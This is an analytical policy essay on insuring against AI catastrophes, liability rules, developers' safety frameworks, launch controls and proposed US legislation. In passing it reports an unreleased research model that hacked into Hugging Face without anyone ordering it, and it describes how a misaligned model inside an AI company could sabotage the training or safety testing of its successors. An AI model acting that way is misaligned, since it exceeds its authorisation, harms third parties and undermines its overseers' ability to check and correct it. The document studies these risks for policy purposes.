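
Trout and colleagues describe the government as society's "de facto insurer of last resort". If an AI failure left millions of people without power or savings, a government would almost certainly step in, whatever it had said beforehand. Companies know this and may take more risks because of it. On this view, a formal backstop adds no risk for taxpayers and lets the government charge for the risk they already bear.

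The first part is convincing. Congress had no terrorism insurance programme before the September 2001 attacks and created one within about a year of them. The second part is less certain, because a formal promise can cost more than an informal one. Without a formal promise, a government might help households and let the developer's investors lose everything, whereas a badly written backstop could oblige it to pay both.

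If voters won't let a government refuse help after a disaster, they probably won't let it hold to a backstop's $100 billion limit either. The Price-Anderson Act comes close to making this explicit by committing Congress to review any accident that exceeds the cap. A government that charges premiums only for the layer it has formally promised to cover is therefore probably charging too little.

### Too few developers, and losses too large

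The nuclear pool raises $15 billion by charging $158 million for each of 95 reactors. Five AI developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise as much, and they would have to pay it just after an AI catastrophe, when their share prices had probably collapsed and lenders were nervous. A mutual of five companies with similar products also wouldn't spread risk very widely.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by also charging cloud companies and large deployers, or by making developers set some of the money aside beforehand. Under the nuclear law, the NRC can also guarantee an operator's payment and take a claim on its plant and revenue in return. Trout and colleagues accept that there are few customers, and they value the mutual partly for the supervision it would provide. Five fierce competitors might supervise each other strictly, but they might also agree not to ask each other difficult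 questions, so a regulator would still need to check their supervision.

Some losses are too large for any of these arrangements. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, about a third of the country's yearly output. If someone used AI to start a comparable pandemic, the government couldn't compensate everyone in full, because it would have to tax or borrow from the people it was trying to pay. Many victims would also live in countries whose governments had never charged the developer anything.

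Trout and colleagues concede that no institution can insure against human extinction. They suggest that insuring smaller disasters with related causes could still help control the risk. That depends on the policy's conditions, such as security requirements for the developer, which apply before a disaster and might prevent it.

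## Whether insurance makes developers more careful

Insurance might prevent some AI disasters as well as paying for them. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. Developers are liable for the harm their models cause.
2. Liability alone deters them too little, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.
3. Insurers with money at stake will inspect developers, price their risks and demand safeguards.
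4. Developers will respond by taking more care or by taking fewer risks.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if insurers' efforts reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, but other organisations funded the research.

### Who is liable, and for what

The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on that group's report, argues that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the costs they cause unless the law makes them liable first. How well liability makes companies bear those costs depends on the legal rule.

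Under negligence, a company pays for an accident only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Suppose a $10 million test would cut the chance that a new model causes a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The test reduces the expected damage by $15 million, which is more than it costs. Under strict liability, the developer's expected liability falls by the same amount, so it has a direct reason to run the test. Under negligence, it has that reason only if a court would consider it careless to skip the test. Trout notes that courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so if no other developer runs the test, one that skips it may owe nothing.

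Negligence liability can also give insurers the wrong incentives. An insurer that covers every developer wants the worst of them to reach the industry's usual standard. But if it helped one developer go well beyond that standard, the others would look careless by comparison and become easier to sue. A liability insurer can also save money by helping customers avoid blame instead of accidents. Strict liability leaves less room for such tactics, which is why Trout thinks it suits insurance better.

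Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that frontier AI should carry strict liability, as keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite already do. Lawmakers have mostly moved the other way. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm, and signed SB 53, which does not focus on liability, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

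The draft SAFE AI Act would go further than current law. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That description fits the Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody had ordered. It fits the faulty sales-tax update much less well, because the businesses that lost money were customers rather than third parties. It also may not cover attacks in which a criminal deliberately uses a model.

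### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

Suppose a small developer is worth $500 million and has a 2 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year would halve that chance and reduce expected damage by $2 million a year, so the developer ought to install it. But the developer can lose only $500 million, so its own expected loss would fall by just $500,000 a year, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

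Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $2 billion of insurance, and the insurer can check whether the safeguard is in place. The developer installs it because doing so lowers the premium by about $2 million. Without the requirement, the developer probably wouldn't buy the policy, because the premium would be at least $4 million a year to protect the owners from an expected loss of $1 million. Trout cites studies of environmental damage in which companies that could not pay for accidents took less care, and one in which an insurance requirement improved matters.

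Insurance gives developers no added reason to prevent damage above the policy's limit. If the accident would cost $200 billion instead of $2 billion, the safeguard would reduce expected damage by $200 million a year. The premium on a $2 billion policy would still fall by only $2 million, so a safeguard costing $3 million would not pay for itself.

Whether this problem affects the leading developers depends on the size of the loss. Trout takes $20 billion as roughly the most insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that themselves, while many start-ups would go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. These judgments are based on finances from 2025, and Anthropic's stock-market listing has since made it easier for Anthropic to raise money.

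Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason developers take too little care, which contradicts Trout's earlier work. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, and guesses that they would not. That is plausible for a $20 billion loss, but no developer could pay for a $10 trillion pandemic.

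Weil's answer to losses this large is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A developer that causes a small accident would also pay for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 1 in 50 chance of causing a $200 million accident through the same flaw. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, which the developer would otherwise ignore. To charge for it, a court would set punitive damages *D* after the smaller accident so that

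D × 1/50 = $1 trillion × 1/10,000

which gives *D* = $5 billion. A large developer could pay that, so the threat could influence it before any catastrophe.

This is difficult because the court has to know both probabilities. If the chance of the catastrophe were really one in a million, the right figure would be $50 million. The US Supreme Court has also said that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and $5 billion is 25 times. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so legislators would probably have to change the law. Some catastrophes might also come without a smaller accident first. Some states, including California, forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so insurers might not be involved. The developer would then face the whole threat, which is good for deterrence but would not bring in an insurer's inspectors.

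### The cyber insurance record

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would use claims to learn which protections worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that this did not happen. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security hardly lowers the price. They check security mainly with questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and raised prices sharply.

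Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI. Loss data is scarce and soon out of date, few insurers have the expertise to assess a model, and insurers competing for a growing market will avoid expensive inspections. They think crude premiums may keep insurers solvent but will do little for safety. Cyber insurers' results are consistent with the claim about solvency. The NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses in 2017, yet Trout reports that American cyber insurers' loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) was only 32.4 percent that year.

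Trout and colleagues take a more favourable view, based partly on differences between insurers. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the quarter with the best results had loss ratios more than 20 percent below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. They think these differences show that choosing customers carefully and requiring safeguards reduced claims.

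This is weak evidence, because each quarter contains only five groups, and sorting them by their results guarantees a gap. If 20 people each toss a coin ten times, the luckiest five will average about seven heads and the unluckiest five about three. A surge in claims also widens the gap in percentage points, even if no insurer has become more skilful. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers did well every year. Trout and colleagues mention low loss ratios at specialists such as Beazley, which sell security services along with insurance. But an insurer can also achieve a low loss ratio without making anyone safer, by charging more or by accepting only customers that were already careful.

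The other figure comes from a survey of German businesses. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70 percent among insured businesses and by 250 percent across the economy. This is better evidence because it compares insured businesses with businesses in general. However, insurers may have turned away the worst-protected companies during those years, which would produce the same pattern even if no company improved its security.

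The best case that cyber insurers made companies more careful concerns one safeguard, multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' caution in the 2010s with helping to make it standard. CSIS says that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in this period, but also that the market never developed a way to verify risk. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true if insurers demanded safeguards that they couldn't properly check.

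Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right that premiums gave companies little reason to improve. But they go too far in saying that insurance "almost certainly won't" make AI safer, because an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks a basic safeguard even if it can't work out the right discount for having one. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection. Such requirements only work when people already know which safeguard to demand, and they know much less about which ones would prevent a model from escaping its developer's control.

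### What nuclear insurers do differently

American Nuclear Insurers, which provides operators' compulsory liability cover, has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff who regularly inspect power plants and give each one a score that affects its premium. Nuclear premiums can differ by up to about 40 percent depending on such findings.

That is a small sum for a power company. The average liability premium is $1.5 million a year, and 40 percent of that is $600,000. A large reactor producing 1,000 megawatts earns more than that in a day if its electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour. If inspections have made plants safer, it is probably much more because engineers found faults and operators fixed them than because operators wanted the discount.

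Operators also inspect each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident, when they realised how much damage to their own plants was uninsured. The institute also accredits training and pools incident reports. The industry's mutual insurer rewards good results with lower premiums. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents then fell sharply, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so the decline can't be credited entirely to insurers and operators. The nuclear record is good evidence that insurers' inspections can work alongside a strict regulator, but not that they can replace one.

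Nuclear insurers were also better than the government at estimating the danger. They estimated about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while the government estimated one for every 20,000 years in a report at the time. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude.

Similarly, malpractice insurers cut premiums by 15–25 percent for anaesthetists who adopted the practices that came out of the Closed Claims Project. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better monitoring equipment also arrived in those years.

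### Trout's test for when insurance reduces harm

Trout's framework has two steps. The first is to ask what makes a company take too little care without insurance and whether an insurer could correct it, which sets an upper limit on what insurance could achieve. The second is to ask whether insurers would make the effort, and whether the benefits would outweigh moral hazard.

Trout finds little for insurers to correct when a product harms its own buyers in small, frequent ways. If a chatbot keeps inventing answers, customers leave, so the developer already has a reason to fix it. The people whom a catastrophe harms may never have been customers. Trout gives several reasons why developers neglect such risks:

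- Companies racing for market share put off work on dangers that may never materialise.
- Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results.
- A disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, but each bears the full cost of its own precautions.
- Founders of start-ups tend to be overconfident, and the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

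As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which about 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to get higher priority. The survey measures opinion, so it can't show how much more research would be worthwhile.

Trout finds that insurers make the most effort to reduce risk for a few large customers with high policy limits. Specialist insurers and mutuals tend to do better than general insurers. Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced harm. The table below applies Trout's main conditions to three industries.

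| Condition that helps insurers reduce harm | Cyber | Nuclear | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few large customers | No | Yes | Yes |
| High limits that include catastrophes | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Specialist or mutual insurers | Some | Yes | A few specialists, with low limits |
| Clear, strict liability | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Slowly changing technology | No | Yes | No |
| Mostly accidents, not attacks | No | Yes | Both |

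Trout concludes that insurance could substantially reduce the risk of AI catastrophes but won't do so by default. Insurers would charge a yearly premium of perhaps 6–10 percent of the coverage limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and they would probably not sell any cover above about $500 million. Trout therefore recommends that the law require the leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from an insurer they do not own outright. Developers could form a mutual insurer to provide it, or the government could require insurers to form a pool.

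The framework helps organise the question, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the benefit, and Trout doesn't try to. The verdict also relies on insurers judging rare disasters better than developers do. The nuclear estimate supports that, but Trout acknowledges that insurers failed badly with dangers they had not thought of, including the September 2001 attacks and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. AI developers currently employ most of the people who understand the technology, so an outside insurer would start out knowing much less. A mutual could use the developers' engineers, but it would lose some independence.

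### How carefully, and how much

A driver can reduce the risk of a crash by driving more carefully or by driving less. Economists call these the care level and the activity level. A developer's care level includes how well it tests its models and how closely it monitors them. Its activity level includes how many models it trains, how many people use them, and how many risky experiments it runs.

Strict liability affects both. Negligence mainly affects care, because a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing however much risky business it does.

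A premium that ignores safeguards can still affect whether a developer launches a product, even if it gives the developer no reason to make the product safer. Suppose a developer could launch an agent that moves money between customers' bank accounts. The agent would earn $40 million a year and cause $50 million in expected harm to other people. A $5 million safeguard would cut the harm to $20 million. The table shows the developer's yearly profit if it has no liability, if an insurer charges anyone selling such an agent $50 million, and if the insurer charges for the actual risk.

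| | No liability | Crude premium | Accurate premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without the safeguard | $40 million | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Launch with the safeguard | $35 million | −$15 million | $15 million |
| Most profitable choice | Launch without it | Don't launch | Launch with it |

The crude premium prevents a launch that would do more harm than good, even though the insurer knows nothing about the developer's safeguards. Trout makes this point in reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, arguing that competition probably leads developers to deploy models too fast and too widely. But the crude premium also prevents the safer launch, which would have been worthwhile, because it charges careful developers for being in a risky industry.

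A premium can discourage an activity only if it rises with that activity. If an insurer bases the premium on revenue, training a dangerous model that the developer never sells does not raise it. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, was carried out mostly by an unreleased research model. To discourage such experiments, an insurer would have to base the premium on the number of risky tests or the computing power they use, and the developer would have to let the insurer measure this.

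The premium also has to be large enough to change a developer's behavior. At 10 percent of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2025. If a company's leaders believe they are in a race to decide humanity's future, as Trout thinks they do, that expense is unlikely to slow them down. Trout guesses that Altman and Musk would ignore a requirement to hold $20 billion in cash, and a $200 million bill would be even easier for them to ignore.

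An insurer could have more influence by refusing cover until the developer fixes a particular problem. That threat is weak today because developers can operate without insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require audits, tests and incident reports directly. They admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers, but a regulator's requirements apply whether or not the developer wants insurance.

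## Launch controls in practice

An insurer can refuse to cover a dangerous model, but only a launch control can keep people from using it. Developers and governments can apply launch controls at six points in a model's life, from the start of training to publication of the weights. At each successive point, the developer can undo less.

| Control point | What the developer can still undo afterwards | What it can't undo |
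|---|---|---|
| Start of training | It can stop the run and delete the model | Harm the model does if it gets out during training or testing |
| Internal deployment | It can cut off staff and automated systems | Faults that nobody finds in code the model wrote, or in newer models it helped train |
| Release to vetted users | It can close accounts, and it knows who held them | What those users learned, such as flaws in other companies' software |
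| General release | It can switch the model off on its own servers | Attacks already carried out, and answers that rivals saved to train their own models |
| Publication of weights | Almost nothing | Every copy that somebody has downloaded |
| Withdrawal | It can restore access | Harm done before the withdrawal, and customers' losses during it |

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's controls, much as if the developer had published the weights. That is why companies' safety rules also cover computer security.

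OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). But somebody must first notice the problem and give the order. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI detected suspicious activity about six days after the break-in ended. The new controls address part of that delay by automatically stopping a job if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet.

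### The companies' own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a framework that links stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model much more dangerous. The table gives one threshold from each framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
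| Example of a threshold | AI research by models doubles the pace of AI progress | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance | A model gives attackers enough help to make severe cyberattacks more likely |
| What follows | Stronger security, logs of all critical AI development, and a risk report with outside review | Safeguards during development as well as at release | A review, before external launch, of the case that the risk is acceptable |
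| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated safety officer, sometimes with the board | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal Google councils |
| Who can change the rule | The board, after consulting a trust | OpenAI | Google |

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stops while less careful rivals continue, the world may end up less safe.

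Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to delay a model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's measures are weaker.

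The first situation is probably rare. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second situation requires strong evidence about rivals' private safety measures. So the promise may seldom apply, although Anthropic can still pause whenever it wants.

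The research threshold is also hard to measure. If developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined effect is that of a 9-fold increase in computing power. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic also requires that AI's contribution to research plausibly explains much of the doubling. Somebody therefore has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

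On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had published an assessment concluding that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. But if even the developer finds it this hard to say when it has met a threshold, an outsider would struggle to prove that it had broken its own rule.

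At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The start of training is the earliest of the six control points, and a developer gives up the most by delaying there because it also delays everything it might have learned from the model.

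Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve. This check is sensible because that argument is the easiest excuse for going ahead. Changes to the policy itself need only the board's approval, after consultation with the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

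OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a model that reached the highest level, Critical, until it had specified safeguards for that level. In August 2026, OpenAI saw early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. It began to rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) and introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release.

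A test result led to expensive new protections before release, so on a charitable reading the framework worked. But the company that wanted to release Astra also decided which protections were enough, while it was rewriting the rules. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Both companies thus let competition weaken their rules, even though competition is one of the main reasons to have them.

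Google DeepMind's framework deals with internal use more directly than many release rules do. It extends the review to large-scale internal deployments when a model reaches certain thresholds for automating AI research, but Google's own councils still judge the result.

State law makes these promises somewhat firmer. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. AEI considers such transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a developer can lawfully lower its standards if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

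### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy, two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers models that could sabotage their users, and one covers automated research. None covers hacking, even though hacking ability was the reason for the company's best-known restriction.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable tool. These organisations included large technology companies and banks, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic added another 150 organisations.

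Adding partners means more flaws are repaired, but it also gives attackers more places to gain access. If each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of its account each month, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is about 5 percent with 50 organisations and about 18 percent with 200. Anthropic can still cut off an attacker's access by closing a stolen account, which it could not do if someone stole the weights.

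A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for a restricted group. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes Fable as a limited version of the more advanced Mythos. Requests to Fable that triggered its safeguards went to a weaker model. This let Anthropic sell Fable widely while trying to withhold its most dangerous abilities. The arrangement fails if an attacker finds a wording that the safeguards miss.

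Three days after Fable's launch, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Anthropic had spent about two months moving from vetted users to a general release, and it reversed that release within hours. It could switch off both models for everyone because it had kept the weights on its own servers, though it could not take back anything users had learned in those three days.

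### What governments can do

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department based its June order on export controls, which are mainly meant to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign countries. American law can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which helps explain why the order covered foreign nationals in the country as well as abroad.

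Export controls are poorly suited to this purpose. The order restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality, so it would have stopped a Canadian nurse in Ohio from using the model to plan shifts while leaving it available to an American criminal. Anthropic probably had no reliable way to sort millions of users by nationality, so it shut the model down for everyone.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what had prompted it or what Anthropic would have to change. The secrecy was a particular problem because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, and the public couldn't rule out a political motive for the order, even though officials may have had good technical reasons.

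The other American controls of 2026 are nominally voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises as a call for cooperation with the private sector. Under the testing framework that followed, companies can submit a model to the government up to 30 days before its public release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). The threshold for qualifying models is classified. In early August, the White House reviewed the framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

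Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord of 29 September covers audits, internal controls and board oversight. At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

In December, Hashim and colleagues described a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". This is plausible, because companies know from what happened in June that the government can force a model off the market within days of its launch, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate with voluntary testing. But Hashim and colleagues make the point only briefly, in a newsletter, and don't mention any model that officials refused to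 approve.

If the government does have a veto in practice, it is unusual in having no public standard or deadline for developers to rely on. A later administration could stop using the veto without changing any law, or use it to punish a company for unrelated reasons.

European law is clearer, but its controls apply later, because developers do not need permission to launch a general-purpose model in the EU. Companies that signed the code of practice send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each new frontier model around the time it launches. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses. These powers work well for a model on the developer's servers, but a recall achieves little once people have downloaded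 the weights.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release, as it did with Mythos. It cannot itself stop a launch, and it influences developers mainly through its findings. They can fix a flaw before launch, and would find it awkward to ignore a serious warning from a government laboratory.

China comes closest to a general rule that developers must seek permission before launch. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, they do this before opening a chatbot to the public. The assessment relies on banks of test questions and mostly tests what the system says, including whether it produces politically forbidden content, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass. China's example shows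 that a government can make registration routine for many products, but it doesn't show that the procedure catches catastrophic risks.

### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face case, so a rule that begins with public launch would not have applied to it. The American testing window is counted back from public release, China's registration covers services offered to the public, and the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

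Some of the worst risks may also come from internal use. According to Anthropic's policy, sabotage by a misaligned model (one with harmful aims of its own) is most likely to matter first inside major AI companies. A model there could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the tests meant to show that they are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment that is already known, or appears only in certain contexts, is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through external use. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from pervasive, undetected misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

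Delaying a public release can even prolong the danger. If a regulator holds back a new model for 90 days while experts test it, the developer can meanwhile run thousands of copies to help build the next model. By the time the public gets the first model, the developer may have a much stronger one that nobody outside has examined. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, and Ortutay reports that its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI.

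A rule can control this only if it applies to what the model does inside the company. Amodei has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. If a developer produces such a model every 180 days and can do no useful work on the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8 percent and a 90-day wait by half. Developers would continue some work with older models, so the actual delay would be smaller.

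OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a control during training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used for aircraft. OpenAI says it is working towards this goal and concedes that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI.

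In some ways, internal use is easier to control than public use. The developer can identify the users, who are employees or automated systems, and record everything they do. Anthropic's August report includes a review before internal deployment, but no outsider has the right to see the evidence and refuse permission. Anthropic's policy is to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, so staff may have been using the model for weeks before the analysis appears.

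Outside evaluators who work inside a company could narrow that gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could discover that a company was ignoring its own waiting period, which a test before public release could not reveal. But Anthropic chose to invite them, and inspectors who depend on an invitation have less freedom than those with a legal right to enter.

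### How long a delay can protect

Downloadable models limit what any delay can achieve. Some of the strongest downloadable models come from Chinese developers, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Once a downloadable model can do what a restricted one can, attackers no longer need the restricted one. They can also retrain the downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and no provider can redirect their requests to a weaker model.

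Suppose a developer finishes a dangerous model and holds it back for *H* months, and a downloadable model of equal ability appears *L* months after the first one was finished. The hold keeps that ability from the public for

min(*H*, *L*) months

meaning whichever is shorter. If *L* is six, a two-month hold protects for two months, but a two-year hold protects for only six.

The gap can change. Holding back a model may slow rivals, who often train their own models on the answers of stronger ones. Theft would shorten the gap, possibly to nothing. Benchmarks may overstate how close a downloadable model is to the frontier in a real attack.

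Six months can still be valuable if defenders use the time. Suppose organisations with early access to a model fix 10 percent of the remaining serious flaws in their software each week. After nine weeks, about as long as Mythos Preview's partners had before Fable's release, 39 percent would remain. After 26 weeks, about 6 percent would. A complete hold on outside access would leave unfixed all the flaws that only the new model could find. Releasing the model to vetted defenders is therefore often better than withholding it, as long as they can keep their accounts secure.

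This works less well for other dangers. Software companies can release a fix overnight, whereas governments may need years to stockpile vaccines or improve hospital ventilation. If an AI model made biological weapons much easier to build, a six-month delay would protect the public far less than it does against hacking.

A delay also shortens the developer's lead. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. The delay may well be worthwhile if the developer uses it to prevent a serious flaw, but repeated delays could let less careful developers catch up. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first.

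A government could ban companies in its jurisdiction from publishing the weights of dangerous models. Publication is the least reversible step that launch controls can block, but even with a domestic ban, people could still download a comparable model from abroad. The United States and China would probably both have to enforce such a ban for it to last. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. The hotline could carry a warning about a dangerous model but would not stop anyone from publishing it.

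## Proposed legal powers to delay or block a model

The United States has no statute designed for holding back a dangerous AI model, so officials used export controls against Anthropic in June. Since then, the White House has relied on an unpublished testing framework that Conner calls de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Several members of Congress and Anthropic have drafted laws that would give the government an explicit power to stop a model, but none has passed.

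### Five proposals

Hashim and colleagues compare three of the proposals that were under consideration in the first week of December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican), and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a fourth proposal. They had published no text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported the bill's terms in September, so the details may have changed. The fifth is a confidential draft that Anthropic circulated to congressional offices and Politico published on 16 October.

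| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private bodies (IVOs) | Government evaluators inside the company | IVOs | Still in dispute | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
| What triggers a decision | Any release of an advanced model | Internal or external deployment | Signs that a model is dangerous | The government judges a model unsafe | A foreseeable, imminent catastrophe |
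| Who has to make the case | The developer | The developer, against government standards | The government | The government, then the developer if it sues | The government, in court |
| What the government may do | Refuse approval | Block a release, halt a model in an emergency, limit growth in capabilities | Block a dangerous model | Block a release | Ask a federal court to block a model |
| State AI laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides those on frontier AI |

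Only the SAFE AI Act clearly covers a model that its developer never releases, such as the one that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face case. In a September letter to the Senate (ARI (2026)), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies called for mandatory, independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and for binding government standards.

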